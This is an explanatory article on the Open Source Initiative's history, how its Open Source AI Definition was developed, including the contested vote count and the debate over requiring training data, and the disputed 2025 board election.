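# The Open Source Initiative's Leadership and the Open Source AI Definition

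## What is the Open Source Initiative, and how did it come to define open source AI?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is a US nonprofit that decides which software licences count as open source. It maintains the Open Source Definition (OSD), a set of ten criteria from 1998, and lists the licences its board has found to meet them. In October 2024, after more than two years of work, the OSI added a second standard, the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), for systems such as language models. Critics objected to the new definition's requirements, especially those on training data, and to how the OSI developed it.

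### A standard without a trademark

The term "open source" comes from a meeting in Palo Alto, California, on 3 February 1998, shortly after Netscape announced that it would release the source code of its web browser. Source code is the text that programmers write and edit, while most users receive a machine-readable program. Programmers had shared source code for decades, and many of them called it "free software". According to OSI's *History of the Open Source Initiative* (2006), those at the meeting wanted a less philosophical and political label, and Christine Peterson suggested "open source". Later that month, Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the OSI. Perens had already drafted the guidelines that the volunteers behind Debian, a free operating system, used to decide what software to accept. Those guidelines became the OSD after the references to Debian were removed.

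The Open Source Initiative applies its Open Source Definition to licences and does not inspect individual programs. A developer who picks a licence from the approved list, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, can call the software open source without asking anyone. Governments and standards bodies also refer to this list.

The OSI's launch statement also gave its mission as owning and defending the "Open Source" trademark, but by June 1999 the application had lapsed. OSI's *Open Source Certification* (2007) preserves a statement by Raymond, then president, that the US trademark office would almost certainly refuse so descriptive a term, and that the OSI would have to "rely on market pressure to protect the concept from abuse". The OSI therefore has no trademark it can use to stop a company from calling a product open source. Its definitions carry weight only with people who recognise them. This is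 one reason it mattered so much who took part when the OSI turned to AI, and whether they thought the process was fair.

### The board and its staff

Volunteers ran the OSI until 2013, when it hired its first full-time staff member, according to its announcement of the search for an executive director. Patrick Masson became general manager that year, and Deb Nicholson followed as interim general manager in August 2020. Slides from the OSI (2020) set out the board's plan to restructure itself, write an agreement for directors to sign and then hire a head of the organisation. Shortly before the new head arrived, the OSI had only one full-time employee.

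On 8 September 2021 the board appointed Stefano Maffulli as OSI's first executive director (OSI, *Open Source Initiative names first Executive Director*, 2021). Maffulli had co-founded the Italian chapter of the Free Software Foundation Europe and built up the developer community of OpenStack, an open source cloud platform. At the same time, the board abolished the office of president, and it has had a chair instead since then.

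OSI's *Organization & Operations* (2009) describes how the organisation divides its work. The board is collectively responsible for the OSI. Each year it appoints its officers, who together supervise the head of staff and can act for the board in urgent matters. A licence committee makes recommendations on new licences but cannot approve them. The executive director manages daily business, staff and volunteers "at the direction of the Board". For the OSAID, the board set the objective, deadline and conditions, and voted on the result. Maffulli, the staff and a hired consultancy organised the work between the board's instructions and its vote.

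### Why a trained model has no obvious source code

A very small model, such as a spam filter, is enough to show the difficulty. Its training data might be ten thousand old emails, each labeled as spam or not spam. Its weights are numbers, one for each word in its vocabulary; "prize" might have a weight of 1.7 and "meeting" one of −0.9. To classify a new email, the filter adds up the weights of the words in it and flags the email as spam if the sum is above zero.

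The training code sets those numbers automatically. It starts with arbitrary weights, goes through the old emails one at a time and, whenever the sum gives the wrong answer, adjusts the weights of the words in that email up or down. Once the weights have settled, the filter needs only them and the few lines of code that do the adding (the inference code), so the owner can throw the old emails away. A language model processes text in a far more complicated way, but it has the same parts, with billions of weights instead of a few thousand.

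The second criterion of OSI's *The Open Source Definition* (OSD) requires developers to supply "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Deliberately obscured code and machine-generated intermediate forms do not qualify. This criterion is easy to apply to ordinary software, because programmers edit the source code and hardly ever the compiled program.

This is not easy with the filter, because two owners who want to modify it may prefer different materials. Suppose it flags too many invoices. One owner might feed it a few hundred genuine invoices and use the training code to adjust the existing weights, which developers call fine-tuning. This is quick and doesn't require the old emails. Another owner might suspect that some invoices in the old emails were labeled wrongly, and want to find and remove them and train again from the start, which does require the emails.

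About 40 people debated this in July 2023 at FOSSY, a free software conference in Portland, Oregon. According to OSI's *Takeaways from the “Defining Open AI” community workshop* (2023), the session began from the assumption that the original dataset is not the preferred form for modifying a model. Some AI developers agreed, provided they had a sufficiently precise description of the data. A few others compared the data to source code, training to compiling, and the weights to the compiled program. The reply was that nobody can modify a program from its compiled form alone, whereas developers routinely fine-tune and retrain models without the original data.

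The OSI's write-up adds that some of the dissenters seemed "less familiar with developing ML systems", but inexperience cannot explain all of the dissent. When the OSAID came out, BigDATAwire (2024) quoted Luca Antiga, chief technology officer of the AI company Lightning AI, who wished that the OSI had required the training data. He also considered that data to be a model's source code or a significant part of it.

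### From podcasts to a deadline

The OSI began working on a definition of open source AI in July 2022 with Deep Dive: AI, a series of six podcast episodes and four online panels. In its early 2023 report on the series, the OSI concluded that the traditional approach to software licensing could not cover AI systems. Eighteen webinars with 37 speakers followed in September 2023.

In June 2023, a small group met for an afternoon at Mozilla's offices in San Francisco. It included staff from Mozilla, Creative Commons, the Wikimedia Foundation and the Internet Archive, as well as Maffulli and three OSI directors. According to OSI's *Towards a definition of “Open Artificial Intelligence”* (2023), the aim was to define "open" in AI "before it's defined for us". The participants generally agreed that the OSD did not fit AI. Most also opposed limits on what people may use a system for, even where they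 sympathised with the ethical aims behind such limits. They were divided on how much of the training data developers should reveal.

At the beginning of 2023, the OSI proposed to its partners a consultation like the one behind version 3 of the GPL, a widely used free software licence. It would run through 2024 and end in 2025. According to the OSI's final report on the process, all the partners were concerned about the length. They feared that each week brought "open source AI" closer to becoming a generic term with no clear meaning, and brought EU regulators closer to writing their own definition without the community's input. They had reason to worry, since the EU's AI Act was to exempt some open source systems from its obligations. The board therefore set October 2024 as the deadline.

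The board attached two conditions. The definition needed support from developers, deployers and end users of AI, and from "subjects", meaning people affected by AI decisions. It also had to come with examples of existing systems that met it. The second condition influenced the argument about data from the start, because a definition so strict that hardly any existing model met it would have failed the board's test, whatever its merits.

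### Workshops and working groups

In autumn 2023 the OSI hired a consultancy, Do Big Good, whose founder, Mer Joyce, led the rest of the process. Joyce's method is called co-design, in which the people a decision affects help draft it, and the organisers deliberately include those whom experts usually leave out.

The first task was to adapt the four freedoms of free software to AI. At workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa in October and November 2023, participants drafted the versions that remain in the OSAID. Anyone must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works and inspect its components, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. The workshops also drew complaints, because people who could not travel could not take part and the OSI did not ask participants to make their names public. In 2024 the OSI moved almost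 everything online and obtained a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a US philanthropy, to pay for outreach beyond North America and Europe.

Before that, some of the discussion took place on a closed mailing list. One participant wrote in the forum thread *We heard you* that they had asked for documentation of processes and roles in late 2023 and been told that transparency was not a priority.

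Once the freedoms were settled, the next question was which parts of a system a developer has to release for people to exercise them. In early 2024, four working groups each examined one system to address this question. Llama 2, Meta's language model, had a restrictive licence and limited scientific detail. BLOOM, from an international research project, also had a restrictive licence but came with extensive documentation. Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, is an open science project with a permissive licence. OpenCV is a long-standing open source library for image processing. The OSI's final report lists 32 members across the groups, including employees of Meta, Google, Microsoft, Intel and Samsung, as well as academics, civil servants and people from African machine learning associations.

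Critics immediately objected to the choice of systems, asking why Llama 2, which could never pass, had a group when the French company Mistral, which had released models under Apache 2.0, had none. One forum member wondered whether the OSI was preparing to accept restrictive licences. Maffulli replied that licences were irrelevant at this stage because the groups were only listing components. The four groups had also voted in much the same way, so a fifth was unlikely to add much, and the OSI was working to a schedule.

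### The vote

The groups worked from the list of components in the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which grades how open a model is. Members voted separately on whether people need each component to use, study, modify or share the system, so one member could give a component up to four votes. Joyce added up the votes from all four groups and sorted the components by how far their totals were from the mean. OSI's *Mer Joyce* profile gives most of the thresholds, and *Report on working group recommendations*, posted on OSI's forum on 1 March 2024, gives the result.

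| Band | Votes compared with the mean | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Required | More than 2 times | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; model architecture; weights; supporting libraries and tools |
| Likely required | 1.5 to 2 times | Data preprocessing code |
| Maybe required | 1 to 1.5 times | Training datasets; testing datasets; usage documentation; research paper |
| Likely not required | 0.5 to 1 times | Model card; evaluation code; validation datasets; benchmarking datasets; other data documentation |
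| Not required | Less than 0.5 times | Data card; evaluation data and results; model metadata; sample outputs; technical report; code for running benchmarks |

The OSI lists only four bands in its final report, leaving out the last. Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris and a member of the Llama 2 group, asked how the organisers would decide where to draw the line among the middle bands. Joyce answered that the line in draft 0.0.6 was below "likely required" because the number of votes dropped sharply there. This made training datasets optional. The OSI has since called the line arbitrary and said it was a way to set up the next test.

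Wherever the cutoff is set, adding up votes across four different freedoms favours components that people need for all of them. If all 32 members had voted that training data was necessary to study a system, but not for any other freedom, it would have received 32 votes, fewer than the 43 for inference code. Yet the OSAID promises all four freedoms, so it is a failure if people cannot exercise even one. A forum member with a background in statistics similarly argued that what people need for the four freedoms follows from the freedoms themselves and should not be settled by polling experts.

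### The recount

In the opening post of *We heard you*, in September 2024, the OSI's staff asked forum members to stop repeating themselves and list their concerns briefly. One member who answered, Sam, worked on an open source AI project at the volunteer research lab Kwaai. Sam had recounted the votes by hand from the working groups' own reports and got a different total for training datasets.

| Training datasets needed to… | Sam's count | OSI staff's count |
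|---|---|---|
| Use | 6 | 1 |
| Study | 15 | 13 |
| Modify | 6 | 6 |
| Share | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 20 |

The difference came from the Llama 2 group, the only one whose members could vote −1, for "not necessary". When Joyce added all the votes together, each −1 cancelled a vote someone else had cast, often in another group. By Sam's count, Zacchiroli alone had cancelled 49 votes, more than everyone else combined. This astonished Zacchiroli, who had voted throughout that people need the training data both to study and to modify a system.

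The staff conceded the point and apologised in the same thread. Joyce explained that the organisers had dropped the negative option after the first group because it made voting too complicated, and had then failed to allow for the difference in the tally. In its final report, the OSI says it removed the −1 votes, recounted the rest and got the same results.

Readers can check that statement for training data against Sam's published totals, which come to 529 votes over 27 components. The mean is 19.6, so "likely required" begins at 29.4 votes, and training datasets, with 28, remain in "maybe required". Sam's list splits some components that Joyce had merged; merging them again raises the mean and leaves training datasets further below the threshold. But Sam also proposed treating training and testing datasets as one component, which would have had 32 votes and crossed the threshold. The OSI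 is right that the −1 votes did not decide the matter, but the result is weak support for any conclusion because it depends on whether those two kinds of dataset are counted together.

Two Meta employees were in the Llama 2 group, and Sam observed that one of them, a lawyer, had voted against requiring data every time. Others in the thread began to write about corporate capture. But training datasets stay in the same band without those negative votes, so Meta's votes do not explain the outcome.

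In *The Missing Third Leg*, Sam made the wider charge that the OSI had made up its mind beforehand, pointing to the first public town hall, in January 2024, where a speaker had already raised the possibility that a detailed description of the data might be enough. Part of this case rests on transcripts that Sam gave to the language model GPT-4o with instructions to look for signs of predetermined positions, and instructions like these tend to produce the findings they describe. The 2023 Portland session is better evidence. According to the OSI's own write-up, the session opened with the assumption that the original dataset is not the preferred form for modifying a model, which suggests which way the organisers leaned. But they asked participants whether a definition could therefore ignore the data, so the session does not show that no argument could have changed the organisers' minds.

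Maffulli defended the process by saying it "was not supposed to be democratic". He said it was meant to be inclusive and to represent many interests, and that the vote had only supplied a hypothesis to test. OSI's *Open Source AI Definition* (2024) weekly update of 4 March had given the vote more weight, describing the compiled votes as "a major milestone of the co-design process". Zacchiroli, whose position fell between the two camps, thought the dispute over the count was mostly a distraction and the decision on data was a political one that the OSI was entitled to make. He asked only that the OSI not claim a consensus of the working groups, because they had split about evenly on training data. Maffulli agreed that there had been no consensus.

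### Validation and approval

The hypothesis was that a definition could make releasing the training data optional, require the code and detailed information about the data, and still separate the right systems from the wrong ones. Pythia should pass, although its dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, while Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and xAI's Grok should fail. From May 2024, volunteers reviewed 13 systems against successive drafts. Most could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents online, and the OSI concluded that it should keep certifying licences rather than try to certify individual AI systems. Maffulli considered the hypothesis confirmed, though he acknowledged that the sample was small. He added that the developers who released their training and data-processing code were also the ones who released their datasets.

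That left little time. In *Initial Report on Definition Validation*, the organisers aimed for a first release candidate, a near-final draft, at the end of June, but forum members were still arguing over draft 0.0.9 in late September. Two release candidates came out before the board voted. In October, participants at a workshop in Paris discussed how developers should handle training data, separately from the text of the definition.

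The OSI's figures for how many people took part are inconsistent. Its final report describes "over 50 volunteers" from more than 30 countries in one place and from nearly 30 in another, where it specifies countries of origin and residence. OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) lists over 100 participants from 27 countries. The figure of over 50 probably counts people with a named role, since the lists of working group members, reviewers and Paris participants contain 54 different names, including Maffulli's. The OSI does not explain the figure of over 100, which may include people who attended the earlier workshops without giving their names publicly.

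Afterwards Joyce asked participants for their views, and nine replied. Several praised the steady pace and the openness to many kinds of people. The *Feedback Report* also quotes one who wrote that the vote had "contributed in the end to reduce the credibility of the process". The OSI's own list of lessons includes a longer timeline. Some companies had been unable to get their management to approve an official position before the text was final.

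The board, chaired by Carlo Piana, approved version 1.0 of the definition in October 2024, and the OSI announced it on October 28, three days before the deadline.

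## What does the definition require, and should it have required the training data?

The OSAID begins with the four freedoms from the 2023 workshops: to use, study, modify and share a system. To exercise them, people need the preferred form for modification, an idea the Open Source Initiative took from the OSD. For machine learning, this form consists of data information, code and parameters. It does not include the training data itself, and most of the dispute is about that omission.

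### What a developer has to publish

Data information is a description of the training data, detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including any that cannot be shared, and disclose its origin, scope and characteristics and how it was obtained, selected, labeled, processed and filtered. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it. The developer must release all this information under OSI-approved terms.

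The definition requires an OSI-approved licence for all the code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data and the settings for training. This goes further than the OSD, which lets developers of open source software use a proprietary compiler. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* justifies the difference on the grounds that compilers are standardised and training code is not.

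Parameters are the weights and other configuration settings, and they too need OSI-approved terms. The drafters wrote "terms" instead of "licences" because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers a model's weights. In a footnote to the first release candidate, the OSI had declined to take a position on whether weights need a licence, which critics found hard to reconcile with the demand for approved terms. The final text allows any legal mechanism, or none if the weights are free by nature. According to the FAQ, developers must still state explicitly that the weights are freely available to all.

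The definition allows developers to require others to release modified versions under the same terms, as some free software licences do. Developers can call a model's weights open source only if they also supply the data information and code used to produce them.

The FAQ describes a skilled person as someone with the current knowledge, experience and competence for the task, but the OSI does not define how close a rebuilt system must be to count as "substantially equivalent". If a model answers 80% of exam questions correctly and a rebuilt version answers 74%, the definition offers no way to decide whether they are equivalent. Since the OSI does not certify AI systems, developers are the first to judge their own releases, and few outsiders can afford to check that judgement by rebuilding a large model.

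### Four kinds of data

How much a developer has to reveal depends on what others can lawfully do with the data. The OSI distinguishes four kinds of data, and *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) gives examples of most of them. Anyone may copy, change and pass on open data, such as OpenStreetMap's maps. Anyone can inspect public data, such as the web pages collected by Common Crawl, as long as it stays online. Obtainable data requires a purchase, subscription or permission. Unshareable data is confidential or barred from sharing by privacy law or a contract.

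Suppose a hospital group trains a model to draft replies to patients. The training data comes from Common Crawl, a news archive bought from a publisher, and the group's own patient records.

| Training data | Kind | What the hospital group must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Public | A description, a list of what it used and where to get it |
| News archive | Obtainable | A description, the name of the archive and where to buy it |
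| Patient records | Unshareable | A description of the records and how it selected, labeled and processed them |

The group has to release the weights, the training code and the code that prepared all three datasets, but it does not have to release any articles or records. Its description of the records should let another hospital build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients, an example the Open Source Initiative uses. That hospital could then download the crawl, buy the archive and train a similar model. But if the two models gave different advice, its engineers could not tell whether the difference came from the patients or from mistakes in the original records.

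### How the data clause changed

Draft 0.0.8 of the Open Source Initiative's definition required that a skilled person be able to "recreate" an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". The drafters listed "the training data sets used" among examples of data information, but their checklist made those datasets optional.

By the first release candidate of *The Open Source AI Definition*, "recreate" had become "build" and the phrase about similar data was gone. The examples had been replaced by a mandatory list that began with "a detailed description" of the data and included "data cleaning methodologies". In the second candidate, the Open Source Initiative changed these to "the complete description" and "data processing and filtering methodologies". Version 1.0 has the same data clause as the second candidate.

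The revisions therefore required more information but never the data itself. Deleting the phrase "similar data" probably made little practical difference, because nobody outside the hospital group could rebuild its model without using other patients' data. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) still includes the deleted phrase in its summary of the final definition.

### A list or a release?

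The OSI has since described its definition in stronger terms. Its FAQ and its *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* both state that open training data "must be shared" and that the preferred form includes "all legally shareable data used in the training process". Its 2025 conference report lists "the complete training data" among the requirements, with detailed information as a substitute when the data cannot be distributed.

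The definition that the board approved does not require developers to release all the training data that the law allows them to. For publicly available data, it requires "a listing". The legal scholars Benhamou and Reymond (2025), in *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, also read the definition as requiring information about the data instead of the data itself.

This often matters little, because a working link to a public dataset is nearly as good as a copy, but it matters a great deal when the developer owns data it has never published. Suppose the hospital group also paid nurses to write 20,000 model replies and owns the copyright. Nobody else can obtain the replies, so they belong on neither list, and the group only has to publish a description of them. Under the FAQ's summary, the group would have to release them, because no law prevents it from doing so. But the board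 approved the definition and the FAQ only explains it, so the group could keep the replies private and still comply. If the OSI wants developers to release such data, it needs to amend the definition.

The FAQ is also inconsistent about the reason for the rule. In one answer, the OSI denies that practitioners necessarily use training data to modify a trained model. In another, it includes all the legally shareable data in the preferred form for modifying a model.

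### Reproducing, studying and modifying a model

Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objects that the public cannot reproduce the scientific process behind a model without its training data. Kühn works at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US nonprofit that supports free software projects. Hatta adds that nobody can audit a model by reading a trillion weights. The only way to check it is to repeat the training and compare the results. Without the original data, outsiders cannot confirm that the published weights came from the published procedure. A similar dataset would not be enough, because any difference in the results might come from the substitute.

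The Open Source Initiative replies that the OSD has never required reproducibility for software either. Some projects voluntarily offer reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the source code gets an identical program. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because people who cannot reproduce a program exactly can still read its source code, whereas people without the training data have only a description and the weights, which they cannot read.

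A better reply is that the data would not be enough to reproduce a model. Training also depends on random numbers, software versions and the exact hardware, and Hatta points out that even a developer who releases every component cannot guarantee that others will get identical weights. Researchers have obtained identical weights for seven models by recording and controlling these factors, but the cost of retraining is a further obstacle for large language models. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Machine-Learning-Assisted Programming that Respects User Freedom*, however, describes current hardware as powerful enough to rebuild such models repeatedly.

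But auditors can learn a lot from the data without retraining. They can search it for a person's name, for exam questions that would inflate a test score, or for the mislabeled invoices in the spam filter described earlier. A description of the labeling procedure would not reveal which invoices were mislabeled. This seems to be the best argument for requiring the data, and the OSI accepts its premise, writing in its FAQ that training data "is important for studying" modern systems.

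The OSI's main defence, from the Portland session, is that developers can modify a system without the original training data. This is true of fine-tuning, but the FAQ's own example of a modified system is one that somebody retrains after removing the non-public data, and that person needs the rest of the data. The definition also promises the freedom to study a system, which may require materials beyond those needed to modify it.

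Supporters say a description is enough for both. OpenForum Europe, a policy group that promotes openness, expects data information to let users look for unwanted bias and work out how to remove it. A description could show that a hospital's records came mostly from older men, but not which records had caused the model to disregard a particular symptom. OpenForum Europe also expects the requirement to change as people learn what information they need.

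A participant in the OSI forum thread *Training data access* rejected the comparison between a model and a compiled program, arguing that the calculations a model performs are fully known even when the training data is not. That is true, but knowing the calculations does not explain why the weights have their values, which is usually what an auditor wants to know.

### Privacy and copyright

The OSI's legal argument is stronger. Many laws that permit training on data restrict resharing it, and privacy rules protect medical records. Much Indigenous knowledge has its own protections, which do not fit open licences. Whether a work is in the public domain varies by country, so a developer may be confident of its own right to use a dataset but unable to promise the same right to a user abroad.

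In a forum exchange under *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, one participant wrote that Japanese law had allowed training on Common Crawl without a licence since 2009. Another pointed out that Debian would still have no guaranteed right to redistribute the data, so it could not host the data even in the non-free section of its archive. Both can be right, because training on data and redistributing it are different acts.

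A developer at Kwaai started the exchange with a post proposing a compromise, which was to require the training data but accept data that anyone can get, whether or not it has an open licence. A participant in *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* proposed much the same thing. The compromise would answer most of the copyright objection, since the hospital group could link to Common Crawl without granting rights it does not have, but it would exclude the news archive and the patient records.

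That seems reasonable for the archive. The OSI compares obtainable data to a component that people must buy for an open hardware design. But builders can often substitute another supplier's component, while a news archive may have a single owner who can raise the price or refuse to sell. A list of links to public data may also become less useful every year, even if it was complete at release. The OSI acknowledges that such data can disappear, and Tarkowski cites research showing that more and more websites block the programs that collect pages for AI training.

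Patient records are the hardest case, and the two sides agree about them more than it seems. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), whose free software definition sets out the four freedoms, does not expect hospitals to publish patient records. FOSS Force (2025) reports that the FSF would call a system trained on unpublished records nonfree, but thinks using it "could be ethically excusable" if it does a specialised job that is vital for society. The software would have to be free, and users would need to be able to train the model further, retrain it from scratch, or both.

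They disagree about the name. A programmer cannot call a whole program open source if a contract forbids anyone to share one of its components, however good the reason for including it. The OSI makes an exception for data but not for code, arguing that otherwise proprietary AI would have a place in medicine and open source AI would not. But a hospital can publish its weights, code and description without the label, and other hospitals could still use them. The exception mainly determines who gets the reputation and any legal advantages of the "open source" label.

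### How many systems would a stricter rule exclude?

The OSI also makes the practical argument that requiring all the training data would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche of systems trained on open data. Kühn considers this reasoning the fundamental flaw in the process, because insisting on a definition that existing systems could meet gave too much weight to whatever the first developers happened to do. Kühn thinks the OSI should have issued recommendations until people understood the technology better, and admits not knowing whether openly licensed data is the only acceptable answer.

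Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed the OSI's validation. Maffulli observed that their developers had also released the datasets, so the same systems would probably have passed a rule that required the data to be available. They might all have failed a rule that also required open licences for the data, because they were trained largely on web text whose authors had granted no such licence. The OSI's warning applies to this stricter rule, not to the compromise from the forum.

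The lenient rule did not bring in the largest companies either. In slides for its *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025), the Open Source Initiative (OSI) noted that none of the top commercial releases met the definition. That also counts against the suspicion, common on the forum, that the OSI wrote the definition to please sponsors such as Google and Meta. Tarkowski mentions critics' fear that Google's Gemma might qualify, but Benhamou and Reymond note that the licence for Gemma 2 prohibits a range of uses, and the definition's first freedom rules out such restrictions. They also call the duty to disclose information "rather expansive", since it has no exception for trade secrets.

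On this evidence, the OSI could have required developers to release all the data they lawfully can, as its later summaries suggest, without excluding any of the five systems. It could have kept an exception for patient records. Supporters of the existing text, including EleutherAI, Mozilla and OpenForum Europe, could have accepted such a rule without giving up the case for medical AI.

### The Free Software Foundation and Debian

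The FSF has kept to its position since the definition came out. On 22 October 2024, six days before the release, it published a preliminary statement calling for free training data as well as free software, as summarised in its *Free Software Supporter* (2024). FOSS Force quotes the FSF's view that "we cannot say" an application is free unless all its training data is. In February 2025, the FSF's slides for the free software conference FOSDEM added that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that in April 2026 the FSF again listed "complete training inputs" among the things users need to control their computing.

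Debian, whose guidelines became the OSD, has not settled on a view. In April 2025 the developer Mo Zhou proposed ruling that models without their original training data or program fail those guidelines, which would keep them out of Debian's main archive. Eight other developers formally backed the motion, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025). Its Debian appendix notes that some of the excluded models might satisfy the OSAID. A stricter alternative, *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025), would also have required developers to obtain all training works legally and honour their licences.

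The discussion showed that Debian's standards are unusual. In *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), Zacchiroli, the computer scientist from the Llama 2 working group, called non-open data "less nasty" than non-free code. A reply explained that Debian wants everything it distributes to be free, while many other free software distributions require this only of code that runs.

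Zhou withdrew the motion in early May, writing in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was "underprepared to vote on this". Hartman (2025), in *Withdrawing my option*, dropped another proposal on 8 May to avoid an accidental vote. The stricter alternative was resubmitted by its author in February 2026, in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026). When Debian did vote on AI that August, the ballot in its *General Resolution* (2026) concerned whether contributors may use language models in their work and did not settle which models Debian can distribute.

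### The Paris workshop and after

The OSI had meanwhile begun to treat the shortage of shareable data as a separate problem. On 10 and 11 October 2024, while the definition was still a release candidate, the OSI and the think tank Open Future brought 20 experts to Paris. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Data and Open Source AI*, they included people from the Mozilla Foundation, EleutherAI and Creative Commons. The experts started from the draft's approach to data and asked how to get more data shared responsibly.

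Tarkowski's resulting paper, published in January 2025, acknowledges that people still disagree about whether an open system needs open data. Its main proposal is to think in terms of data commons, in which communities share data under rules that protect them, instead of treating data as either open or closed. For instance, a community that records its own endangered language might allow AI training only by developers who give their improvements back. The paper warns that without such rules, communities may keep their data private for fear that large companies will exploit it.

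This could make the dispute less important by giving developers more data they can lawfully share. But Tarkowski acknowledges that few data trusts or cooperatives have worked in practice and fewer have grown large, and that conditional sharing can become ordinary proprietary control. A dataset that only approved developers may use would also fall short of the open data the FSF wants. In May 2026, RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* still found no consensus on data licences or who should decide about them.

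The OSI has not yet changed the definition's data clause. In its February 2025 slides, it called version 1.0 "a conversation starter" and planned to fix major issues by the last quarter of 2026. On 21 October of that year, it held the first *Open Source AI Salon* (2026) in Raleigh. *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), announced on 10 November, describes the event as the start of a series on the definition's future.

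## Who has led the OSI since the definition, and how are its leaders chosen?

Three people have headed the OSI's staff since the definition came out: Stefano Maffulli until October 2025, Deborah Bryant as interim director until April 2026, and Duane O'Brien since then. They answer to the board, which hires the executive director and approved the definition. In March 2025, opponents of the definition ran for seats on that board. The OSI left three candidates out of the count, and in early 2026 it called off that year's election.

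### Who fills the seats

The sitting directors of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) appoint every member of its board, which has room for twelve. Paying individual members vote on four of the seats, and affiliates, which are organisations such as Debian that have joined the OSI, vote on another four. The OSI treats both votes as advice. The board fills the last four seats without a vote from either group.

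The OSI introduced the votes more than a decade ago. Simon Phipps, a guest at the Open Source Initiative's *2026-01-16 Board Meeting* (2026), recalled that the OSI did so because letting a small number of people choose the board had seemed wrong. The directors usually followed the results, so many members mistook the votes for ordinary elections.

### The 2025 nominations

Bradley Kühn (also spelled Kuhn) of the Software Freedom Conservancy, an early critic of the definition, ran on a joint platform with Richard Fontana, a Red Hat lawyer and former OSI director. They opposed the definition and called for loosening the agreement that directors must sign. Kühn sought an affiliate seat and Fontana an individual one. Luke Faraone, a Debian developer, also wanted to run as an opponent of the definition.

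Nominations closed on 17 February. Faraone's arrived about three hours after that date had ended in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), when it was still 17 February in California, where both Faraone and the OSI are based. FOSS Force's *OSI's Questionable Election Returns Questionable Results* reports that the rules on the OSI's website and one of its two emails to members did not mention a time zone. The OSI refused the nomination, saying that accepting it would be unfair to the other candidates. When a similar problem arose over voting times a couple of years earlier, the OSI extended the hours.

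A second mistake affected more people. The OSI had advertised one affiliate seat and two individual seats instead of two affiliate seats and one individual seat. It corrected this on 3 March, after nominations had closed but before it sent the ballots. *Repeated Mistakes Lead to Unfair OSI Elections* (Kühn, 2025) explains why correcting the ballots was not enough. Debian had nominated nobody because it did not want to compete with Kühn for what seemed to be the only affiliate seat. If it had known there were two, it would have nominated Faraone a week before the deadline. Other affiliates may have held back for the same reason.

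Kühn acknowledged benefiting from the mistake, which left few rivals for two seats. Kühn did not think anyone had rigged the election but asked the OSI to reopen nominations for a few days. In the forum thread *OSI's board of directors in 2025*, a participant who thought the reform candidates had generated "quite a bit of heat" still agreed that the wrong seat numbers made the election materially less fair. The OSI went ahead with the election without reopening nominations.

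### The board agreement

Voting closed at 10:00 Pacific time on 17 March. An hour later, according to Kühn's *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* (2025), the OSI told all the candidates to sign the board agreement within 47 hours, before it would announce the results. Kühn's *Signing Board Agreement Merely To Be Considered for a Directorship?* (2025) reproduces the email, which called this "a hard deadline". Kühn writes that Fontana had asked at an orientation session in February whether candidates needed to sign, and that the board's chair, Tracy Hinds, had confirmed that only those who won a seat would have to.

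Much of the Open Source Initiative's *Board Member Agreement* is routine. Directors approve the budget, represent the OSI at events and comply with US law. The disputed clause lets directors disagree while the board is deliberating, but then requires them to "support publicly all Board decisions, especially those that do not have unanimous consent". Fontana called this a "self-imposed gag order". A director who thought the OSAID was a mistake would have to support it in public, not just keep quiet after losing the vote.

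Kühn and Fontana signed copies with that clause struck out. A third candidate, Bentley Hensel, signed the agreement but returned it after the deadline. The OSI removed all three before counting the votes.

Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election* gives the OSI's side. Maffulli said the OSI had heard during the voting that some candidates might not intend to sign the agreement, although signing had become mandatory. Hinds said that the agreement had existed in its current form for five years and that nobody had previously run while publicly refusing to sign it. Kühn insisted that the altered copies were sufficient and accused the OSI of tampering with the ballots. Maffulli replied that the copies were not the agreement the board had sent or the one everyone else had signed.

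The two sides disagree little about the facts. The OSI had good grounds for saying that Kühn and Fontana had not accepted its terms, and a board that makes its own appointments may set conditions for them. This justifies refusing to appoint someone, but it does not explain why the OSI could not count the votes first, or why it imposed the condition after members had voted. The OSI partly conceded the second point in an April update to its *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025), where it said that in future it would check candidates' eligibility before voting began and ask them to sign a candidate agreement when nominated.

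### The uncounted votes

The same announcement gives the results.

| | Affiliate vote | Individual vote |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 2 | 1 |
| Ballots cast | 48 | 159 |
| Valid ballots | 47 | 148 |
| Candidates counted | 4 | 5 |
| Candidates removed | Kühn | Fontana, Hensel |
| Winners | Carlo Piana, Ruth Suehle | McCoy Smith |

Piana had chaired the board when it approved the OSAID. Suehle was president of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open source projects, and Smith is an intellectual property lawyer.

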